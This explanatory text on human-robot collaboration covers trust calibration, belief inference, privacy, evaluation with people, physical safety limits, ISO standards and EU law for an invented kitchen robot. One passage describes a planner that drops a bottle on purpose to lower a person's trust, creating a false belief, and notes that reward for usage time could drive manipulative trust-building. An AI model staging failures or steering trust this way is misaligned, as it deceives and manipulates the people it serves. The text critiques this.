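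People can also trust a robot too little. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe people clearing a table with a robot arm that could handle everything on it. Newcomers stopped the robot from taking the wine glass because they were afraid the glass would break. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Munjal Desai and others, who found that early failures reduced trust far more than later ones. People could therefore trust two robots very differently even if both failed equally often, depending on when the failures came.

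### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tested whether a friendly manner protects a robot's reputation when it errs, as designers often hope. Fifty men talked face to face with the robot Pepper in sessions that lasted about two and a half hours, according to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*. One group met a Pepper that gestured, nodded and made eye contact, and the other met one that spoke the same lines without moving. A hidden operator controlled both from a script.

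Each participant interacted with the robot Pepper three times, and Pepper made errors only in the third interaction. After some small talk, he chose the most useful of three items for a desert island, and Pepper argued for one he hadn't chosen. He also ranked five paintings and could revise the ranking after hearing Pepper's critique. In the third interaction, Pepper interrupted him, made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons and asked him to repeat himself. The researchers recorded activity at the front of the brain with a wearable light sensor, measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva, asked about trust, and counted how often he changed a decision to match Pepper's advice.

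Errors reduced trust in both the expressive, moving robot and the still one, and cut their influence on decisions by more than half. With the expressive robot, activity also rose in two brain regions that people use to notice broken expectations and to work out what others intend. Men with higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, during the expressive robot's errors trusted it less. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) interpret this as suspicion in their article for general readers, *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when it messes up*. In their view, people treated the moving robot's errors as social offences and the still robot's errors as faults in a machine.

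The finding about reliability is more secure than the one about charm. An exploratory analysis linked brain activity to oxytocin, then to lower trust and then to less influence, but these correlations can't show that one step caused the next. Errors always came last in these sessions, so fatigue may have contributed, although Topoglu and colleagues report small supporting effects from an analysis that varied the order. All the participants were young men, and nobody tested whether an apology would have repaired the damage.

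These results need not contradict the evacuation study, where a robot's mistakes seemed to make no difference, because the two situations were very different. People in the evacuation had seconds to decide and faced a robot that appeared to be there for emergencies, whereas Pepper's partners had time to think and opinions of their own. Pepper's tasks also had no correct answers, so the study could measure the robot's influence but not whether a man who ignored its view of a painting was relying on it too little or the right amount.

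### What people believe about the robot

A person's trust in a robot depends on what they think it will do. *Trust in the Danger Zone* notes that people's mental models of technology are often incomplete or inaccurate, and that people generally trust robots more with practical analyses than with social judgments. A robot could ask people what they believe about it, but it may also be able to infer this from how they move.

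Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, had 102 people online steer a figure past a virtual robot on a grid. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed spot or chased the player. The researchers told participants which of these to expect and made them answer a question about it correctly before they began, so they knew what each person believed. Their program then worked backwards from the player's moves:

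$P(m|ξ) ∝ P(m) Π_i P(a_i|s_i,m)$

Here $m$ is what the person believes about the robot and $ξ$ is the path they took. Each factor is the Boltzmann probability of one move, given that belief. People's moves revealed information about their beliefs, but the inferences could be noisy. The experiment gave everyone an accurate belief from a list of four, so it is only indirect evidence that a robot could detect a mistaken belief.

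This could prevent an injury in the kitchen. Suppose the woman passes close behind the robot's arm. If people do this 80% of the time when they think the arm will stop for them and 20% of the time when they don't, the robot should raise its estimate of the probability that she expects it to stop from 50% to 80%. If it can't see behind its arm, it should warn her or hold the arm still until she has passed.

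### Planning around trust

Chen and colleagues built a robot that plans with the person's trust in mind. Their *trust-POMDP* adds one hidden variable $θ$, the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7, to the ordinary description of the task. Trust changes according to how the robot performed:

$θ_{t+1} ∼ N(α_e θ_t + β_e, σ_e)$

$N$ is a bell curve around the expected new level of trust. The values of $α_e$, $β_e$ and $σ_e$ depend on whether the robot succeeded, failed or had the object taken from it by the person (this $β$ is unrelated to rationality). With invented values of $α_e = 0.9$ and $β_e = 0.7$ after a success, a trust of 4 would rise to $0.9 × 4 + 0.7 = 4.3$ on average. A second learned rule gives the probability that someone with trust $θ$ will step in. Chen and colleagues fitted the model to 222 people online, who watched videos of the robot clearing a table and rated their trust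 after every object.

The last column of the table follows from their rewards.

| Object | Robot clears it | Robot drops it | Person takes it instead | Chance of success at which the robot should try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed water bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | Any |
| Can of fish | 2 | -4 | 0 | Above 0.67 |
| Wine glass | 3 | -9 | 0 | Above 0.75 |

When a robot is clearing a table, a planner that ignores trust takes the glass first because it is worth most, and a nervous partner intervenes. The trust-POMDP, a planner that estimates the person's trust, starts with the three bottles, which people let the robot move even if they trust it very little. It leaves the glass until its estimate of their trust is high enough. In experiments with 201 people online and 20 with a real arm, people intervened significantly less often when the robot used the trust-POMDP. The robot never failed in these comparisons,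 so more trust was always better.

If the robot drops the glass half of the time, letting it try is worth $3 × 0.5 - 9 × 0.5 = -3$ points on average, so someone who trusts it completely loses points that a more suspicious partner would have kept. A robot that maximised trust would do the easy jobs well, hide its weakness and then break the glass. Chen and colleagues' planner instead sometimes drops a bottle on purpose, so that the person will step in when it reaches for the glass. Dropping the bottle gives up 1 point. If the person would otherwise have let the robot try the glass, the drop raises the expected score whenever it increases the chance that they intervene by more than 1/3.

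Staging a failure lowers trust where it is too high, but it doesn't make the person's beliefs accurate. Because the model has only one number for trust, it can't represent someone who rightly trusts the arm with bottles but not with glasses. The staged failure leads to the right result with the glass by giving the person a false belief about how well the arm handles bottles. A model that represents abilities separately, like Azevedo-Sa and colleagues', would at least let the robot try to give the person an accurate belief.

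Chen and colleagues explain that their robot arm could not speak. A robot that can talk should just say that it often drops glasses. Their model also assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them, but people who learned that the drops were staged might reasonably begin to expect it.

The planner raises or lowers the person's trust only when this increases the reward, not for the sake of calibration, and it ignores trust when the person's help isn't needed. If a manufacturer rewarded it for hours of use, the same mathematics would lead it to build trust that keeps people using it.

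### Steering, dependence and exposure

Robots can influence people in small ways. Pepper changed some decisions about paintings and imaginary survival gear, and the trust-POMDP affected when people intervened. The University of Manchester describes an exercise in which people showed more confidence in a machine with a human-sounding voice, although they said afterwards that they preferred a robotic one. This is the most worrying of the three results, because a human-sounding voice is no evidence that a machine works, and the people seem not to have noticed its effect on them.

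None of these experiments shows a robot manipulating someone against their interests at home over months, but the fear is reasonable, because a robot that can tell when the woman is tired can also tell when she is least likely to refuse. To separate manipulation from ordinary advice, a designer could ask whether the influence would still work if the person knew the reason for it. Saying "I drop glasses half the time" works just as well if she knows why the robot said it, while a staged accident with a bottle doesn't.

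There is even less evidence on dependence. In the *Nautilus* interview, Dey expects some people, especially older ones, to attribute emotions to companion robots. She thinks this may be good for someone lonely but bad if the robot falls short of what the person expects. The interviewer mentions chatbots that led users into delusional thinking, which is a reason for concern about talking robots but not evidence about them.

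Practical dependence could arise even if the woman's trust is perfectly calibrated. A very reliable robot that works on 98% of days will still be out of order about seven days a year. If she has stopped reaching for the kettle because the robot always fetches it, even when she could have done so herself, she will find those days harder than she did before she had a robot. A builder who measures only how well the pair do together will miss this, so it would make sense to check occasionally how she manages alone.

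A robot can expose private information without anyone meaning harm. After watching her open the low cupboard first on five mornings, the kitchen robot estimated a 0.92 probability that she had trouble reaching. She never told it about her shoulder, but the estimate is now health information stored in a machine that other people may be able to access. Guests could also work out that she has a problem if they notice that the robot lifts things down only for her. People also reveal things through movements they have no reason to guard, as Brooks and Szafir's players did. The robot may also guess her mood, and the law restricts such guesses in some settings.

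The *Nautilus* article describes a hypothetical, more capable version of Paro, a robotic seal for people with dementia. The robot would learn that 96-year-old Sally gets anxious in the evenings and hasn't mentioned her daughter for two weeks. A carer might be glad to know this, but Sally might not want anyone to know, and it would be just as useful to someone trying to sell her something.

Dey proposes letting people supervise what a robot learns, training it on controlled experiences before deployment, and restricting access to some models, though she generally supports open-source work. She accepts that supervision won't remove the problem. Supervision also conflicts with privacy, because anyone who inspects what the robot has learned from Sally's evenings can find out how she spends them.

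The robot can reduce the conflict by storing less. The instruction "Offer to bring the kettle down when she is alone" is enough for it to help with tomorrow's tea, and reveals less than a stored estimate of how high she can lift her arm. Someone who read the instruction could still guess the reason for it, so she should be able to read it before anyone else does and delete it.

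## Testing the robot and limiting the harm it can do

The robot in the invented kitchen acts on estimates that may be wrong in ways its own software can't detect, so its builder needs evidence from outside the robot. It makes sense to start with recordings of people cooking and with simulated partners, because these tests can't hurt anyone. Trials with real people should come only after the builder has shown that the robot's physical limits hold even when it has misread the person completely.

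### Checking the predictions

The builder records people cooking, holds back some of the recordings, and measures how well the robot's model of people predicts what they do in them. The held-back recordings should come from people who don't appear in the training data. If the model was trained on half of one woman's recordings, predicting the other half may show only that it has learned her habits.

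Log loss, where lower is better, is a suitable score because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the person makes tea, a model that gave soup a probability of 0.6 and tea 0.4 scores 0.92, while one that gave soup 0.99 and tea 0.01 scores 4.6. But the model with the best score isn't always the best one to use. In the AssistanceZero study, the best assistant wasn't the one trained with the simulated builder that predicted single moves most accurately.

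The builder also has to check whether the model's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that things it rates at 0.9 happen about nine times in ten. A common measure sorts the predictions into bands and averages the errors:

$ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N)|f_b - p_b|$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in band $b$, $N$ is the total number of predictions, $p_b$ is the average probability the model gave in that band, and $f_b$ is the fraction of those predictions that were right. Suppose the robot gave soup a probability of 0.90 on 100 mornings, and the woman made soup on 75 of them. Getting out the stock was worth only $3 × 0.75 - 2 = 0.25$ on average, while asking would have been worth 0.60. The robot never asked, because 0.90 is above its threshold of 0.87.

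A model can look well calibrated on average and still be badly wrong about one group of people. Suppose a model always gives soup a probability of 0.89, and 90% of the recordings show people who can reach the high shelf. If soup is the right answer 92% of the time for them and 57% of the time for everyone else, it is right 88.5% of the time overall, so the model looks almost perfectly calibrated. The builder has to check each group separately to find the problem.

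Written theory-of-mind tests can't replace these recordings. *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises a growing complaint that such tests rely on static, artificial scenes described from an outside observer's point of view. A kitchen robot is part of the scene, and its actions change what the woman believes and wants.

### Why success with simulated partners misleads

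A robot can practise with simulated partners millions of times. In competitive games like Go, programs that trained only against other programs have beaten human experts. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two tiny games to explain why this success doesn't carry over to teamwork. In the competitive game, the program plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the shared game, it chooses an option worth 8 if both partners play well, but they both get 1 when the human makes a mistake.

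The researchers tested the idea in a simplified version of Overcooked, which later became the standard test of this kind. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens, split the games in half, and trained an imitation model on each half. One model served as a training partner and the other as a *human proxy*, a stand-in for real people in the tests.

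Agents that had trained with copies of themselves, or with a population of similar agents, scored very well when paired with agents like themselves but struggled to match even a plain imitation model when paired with the proxy. An agent that had trained with the first imitation model did much better with the proxy. A planning program did well with an exact model of its partner but got stuck in loops when its model came from the other half of the recordings.

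Sixty people then played online, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation model scored significantly higher than the others, but its lead was smaller than in simulation. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in two, where the imitation model was a poor model of people.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap shrank because people adapted. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-trained agents acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The proxy couldn't learn to step aside as a person can, so it made these agents look worse than they were with people. But the score with people left out the effort of working around the agents, which matters if the person has a stiff shoulder.

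The obvious remedy, training with more varied partners, can still fail if the partners differ in skill and style but all want the same thing. One popular method, fictitious co-play, uses many self-trained agents and includes half-trained versions of them to represent less skilled players. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a failure in a kitchen where tomato soup took more moves than onion soup. Every partner in the pool therefore made onion soup, and when a person tried to make tomato soup, the agent spoiled it.

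Tests with unfamiliar partners can have a similar blind spot. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a separate set of test partners but trains them by the same procedure as the training partners, so they are new partners of a familiar kind. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) also tests styles from outside the training range, in teams of two and three. It uses only kitchens where a high score requires cooperation, which is a sensible precaution because an agent could otherwise score well by working alone.

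In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers on cooperating with new partners in the cooking game Overcooked, and say almost all of them ignore new surroundings. They first train a set of partner agents across computer-generated kitchens. A new agent then practises with those partners in varied kitchens and also learns to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only by anticipating what its partner will do.

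Agents that had each trained in a single kitchen failed when paired with AI partners in 100 new kitchens, where the new agent did best. Seventy-three people then each played with six agents, in random order, in two standard kitchens. The new agent scored highest, and people rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating. It hadn't trained in those two kitchens, but four of its five competitors had, which makes the result more impressive. However, each game lasted only 200 steps, and people didn't play in the 100 new kitchens.

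None of this covers false beliefs, because both players in the standard game can see everything. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery* counts this as an advantage, since any difficulty must then come from the partner's behaviour. That is reasonable for isolating one problem, but a good score doesn't show how a robot would act when someone has a false belief, like the woman who was out when it moved the tea. The game also leaves out physical limits, such as a bad shoulder, and injuries, such as burns.

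### What to measure with real people

A user study should compare the robot with the person working alone and with a simpler robot that only fetches things on command. Without the second comparison, the builder can't tell whether the human model contributes anything. For each condition, the study should record at least these measures:

- *Task outcome*: whether the person got what she wanted, and how long it took.
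- *Wrong help*: the share of the robot's actions that she didn't want. A robot that does nothing scores zero, so the study also has to count *missed help*, the occasions when she needed something and the robot didn't offer.
- *Corrections*: how often she had to stop, undo or redirect the robot.
- *Workload*: how demanding the task felt. A common questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, asks about mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they did.
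- *Satisfaction*: whether she liked the robot and would use it again.

Satisfaction can't replace the other measures. People in the evacuation study followed a robot they had just watched fail, so willingness to rely on a robot is poor evidence that it is reliable.

Studies can also count physical interference. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports the number of collisions between person and agent per soup delivered, which a team score can hide. It also finds that teams with a person generally scored lower than teams of two agents, and attributes this to differences in people's experience with the game. That may be right, but a builder shouldn't assume it, because low scores with inexperienced people may mean that the robot is hard to work with.

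Guy Hoffman proposed a widely used set of measures for *fluency*, or how smoothly two partners work together. They are the percentage of time the person is idle, the percentage the robot is idle, the percentage both are active, and the delay between one partner finishing and the other starting. Suppose making tea takes 100 seconds, and the woman is busy for 70 of them, the robot for 60, and both at once for 35. Her idle time is 30%, the robot's is 40%, and their concurrent activity is 35%. Hoffman also uses questionnaires, because a team can be efficient without feeling fluent, or the reverse.

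These timings don't show whether the help was right. If the robot brings the pan the moment she turns round, but she wants the kettle and has to push the pan aside to reach it, both partners are still busy and there is no delay. The measures also count her idle time as waste, so a robot would improve its score by hurrying her, even though someone with a painful shoulder may want to rest while the robot works.

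### Testing with the people who need the help

Most studies in this field recruit students, research staff or online workers. A student with a weight strapped to his arm is a poor stand-in for the woman in the kitchen, who has spent years adapting her cupboards and habits to a stiff shoulder.

Different impairments make different parts of the robot's model of a person inaccurate. Slurred speech makes answers less reliable. Poor memory makes it less safe to assume that people go on believing what they last saw or heard, so a robot that told someone an hour ago that the tea had been moved may be wrong to think they still know. The builder should recruit people with each impairment the robot is meant to handle, and report the results for each group instead of averaging them.

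These groups will often be small, so the absence of serious problems in one is weak evidence of safety. If none of ten people with tremors has a serious problem, the true rate among people with tremors could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Three hundred successful trials with the same ten people don't lower this limit much, because they provide little information about other people. Early trials should therefore use cold water and plastic cups.

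### Limits that hold when the model is wrong

However well the robot does in these tests, it will sometimes misread someone, so its physical safety can't depend on the human model being right. The confidence-aware flying robot gave people more room when its predictions failed. This is useful as an extra layer of protection, but it isn't enough on its own, because a robot can become more confident while it is wrong, as the kitchen robot did about the woman's shoulder.

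The simplest protection is distance. A robot that senses people nearby can stop before anyone reaches it if it keeps at least this far away:

$S = v_H(T_r + T_s) + v_R T_r + B + C$

$v_H$ is the speed at which the person might approach, $v_R$ is the robot's speed, $T_r$ is its reaction time, $T_s$ is its braking time, $B$ is its braking distance, and $C$ is an allowance for sensor errors. Safety calculations for industrial robots commonly use 1.6 metres per second for $v_H$, unless the system measures the person's speed. If the kitchen robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, brakes in 0.3 seconds over 0.08 metres and needs an allowance of 0.2 metres, $S$ is 0.97 metres.

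Suppose the builder lets the robot use its prediction that the person will stay at the table. $v_H$ becomes zero and the required distance falls to 0.33 metres, which is much more convenient in a small kitchen. But if she steps towards the arm, she covers 0.64 metres before it has stopped. A good rule is to let the human model make the robot slow down sooner, but never let it relax the limit.

A robot that hands someone a cup can't stay a metre away, so close work needs limits on speed and force. For a brief knock against a free body part, a standard estimate of the highest safe speed is

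$v = F/\sqrt{μk}$

where $F$ is the permitted force, $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, and $μ$ combines the moving masses of the robot and the body part. With 280 newtons permitted on the chest, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, a body mass of 40 kilograms and an arm with an effective mass of 3 kilograms, the limit is about 1.1 metres per second. If the arm is carrying a full two-kilogram kettle, the limit falls to about 0.8.

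The formula doesn't account for what is in the kettle. A nudge well within the force limit can still tip boiling water over her hand, so the robot needs separate rules for hot and sharp things, such as using a lidded container and never carrying boiling water while someone is within reach.

The last protection is the off switch described earlier, which works regardless of what the software has inferred. The woman has to be able to reach it, so it helps to have a button on a wristband as well as one on the robot. Cutting the power instantly may make the arm drop whatever it is holding. If the robot is holding a hot pan, a controlled stop, which brakes the arm before cutting the power, is usually safer, provided the brakes can hold the arm up.

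### What the standards cover

ISO, the international standards body, has published several documents on robot safety, but none sets a maximum error rate for inferring what a person wants.

| Standard | What it covers | What it requires | Errors in inferring intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025), two parts | Industrial robots, and the workplaces built around them | Risk assessment, reliable safety functions, stops, and safeguards for people working close to the robot | Not covered as such; the safeguards apply whatever the person intends |
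| ISO/TS 15066 (2016) | People and industrial robots sharing a workspace | Separation distances, or force and pressure limits for each part of the body | Not covered as such |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots, including mobile servants | Risk assessment, limits on hazardous contact, stops, and protection against wrong autonomous decisions | Covered only in general terms |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes most of ISO/TS 15066, but it excludes household robots. ISO 13482 is the closest fit for the kitchen robot. It requires that wrong decisions don't create an unacceptable risk. The builder can meet this requirement by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the harm they can do. Mistaking tea for soup would count as a wrong decision, but the standard doesn't specify how to test for it.

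The contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 should also be applied with care in a home. They are based on measurements of when healthy adults begin to feel pain, and lighter contact may injure an older person with thin skin or fragile bones.

### The law in the European Union

As of December 2026, machinery sold in the European Union (EU) still falls under the Machinery Directive of 2006. The new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* from the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA). Some older pages give 14 January, which the EU's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* corrected. Manufacturers have no period in which they can choose between the two laws, according to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV).

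The Regulation requires machinery to be safe in its intended use and in any use the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. It exempts machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, so the robots in many of the studies described here need not meet the rules for a product used in someone's home. The law firm Gowling WLG explains in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) that if a machine uses self-evolving machine learning for a safety function, an independent body must certify the machine. The machine must also stay within defined limits however its behaviour evolves. The same principle applies when a robot's model of a person is not allowed to change the separation distance.

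The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also takes machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

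Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves a gap of about two years. In its example, a forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a worker, and there is no record that could explain why. Manufacturers may follow AI standards in the meantime, but the article points out that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. The general safety duties for machinery still apply during the gap, so the criticism concerns AI-specific duties, such as those on data quality.

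It is unclear whether goal inference would count as a safety component. The amended definition covers parts meant to prevent harm and parts whose failure endangers people. According to the law's preamble, software meant only to assist users has no safety function, which would seem to exclude a program that guesses whether a user wants tea. But if a wrong guess leads the arm to pour hot stock, the program could still count as a part whose failure endangers people. The builder has a stronger argument that it doesn't if the arm's physical limits are independent of the guess.

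The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work and in education has applied since 2 February 2025. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that it covers inferences from biometric data, which includes posture and movement under the Commission's guidelines. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but these are narrow under the guidelines and don't cover general monitoring for stress or burnout, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so the ban may still allow a factory robot to detect that a worker is tired and slow down.

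The ban may not cover intentions. Its text mentions only emotions, but the Dutch data protection authority reads it as covering both. The Act's wider definition of an "emotion recognition system" explicitly includes inferring intentions from biometric data, and such systems are high-risk where they aren't banned. Read literally, that might include a home robot that infers from a woman's movements that she is making soup. Lawmakers seem unlikely to have intended this, but a builder should get legal advice before December 2027. The guidelines define a workplace broadly, so a home robot that tracked a visiting carer's mood could fall under the ban. However, they aren't binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

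### A test plan for the kitchen robot

The following plan is invented. The robot must pass each stage before it starts the next. If a result falls between pass and fail, the builder changes the robot and repeats the stage with new people or new partners.

| Stage | Set-up | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recordings | 20 people with full reach and 20 with limited reach, all new to the model; 10 occasions each on which the robot would act without asking | Right at least 184 times out of 200 in each group | Right fewer than 174 times in either group |
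| 2. Simulated partners | 10 kinds not used in training, including one who changes goal and one who misses a moved object; 300 meals with each | Wrong help in at most 15 meals with every kind | Wrong help in more than 30 meals with any kind |
| 3. Physical limits | 3,000 approaches by a moving dummy while the robot's goal estimate is deliberately wrong | No breach of the distance or force limits | One breach |
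| 4. Test kitchen | 24 people, 12 with limited reach or grip; each cooks alone, with a fetch-on-command robot and with this one | In each group, at most 1 action in 20 is wrong help, with at most one correction per meal and a lower workload than with the command robot | More than 1 action in 10 is wrong help in either group, or the robot once moves hot liquid without approval |
| 5. Home trial | 12 homes for six weeks | Every "stop" takes effect within half a second, and people reach for things unaided at least 90% as often as before | One "stop" fails, or anyone needs treatment for an injury |

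The first-stage pass mark of 184 out of 200 is based on the robot's 87% threshold for acting without asking. A robot that reaches it is unlikely to have a true rate below 87%. In the third stage, 3,000 approaches without a breach would put the breach rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of approach the dummy made.

The home trial gives much weaker evidence about injuries. Twelve homes for six weeks is 504 days of use, and a trial of that length could record no injuries even if the true rate were about two per home per year. The builder would have to keep counting injuries after the robot goes on sale.
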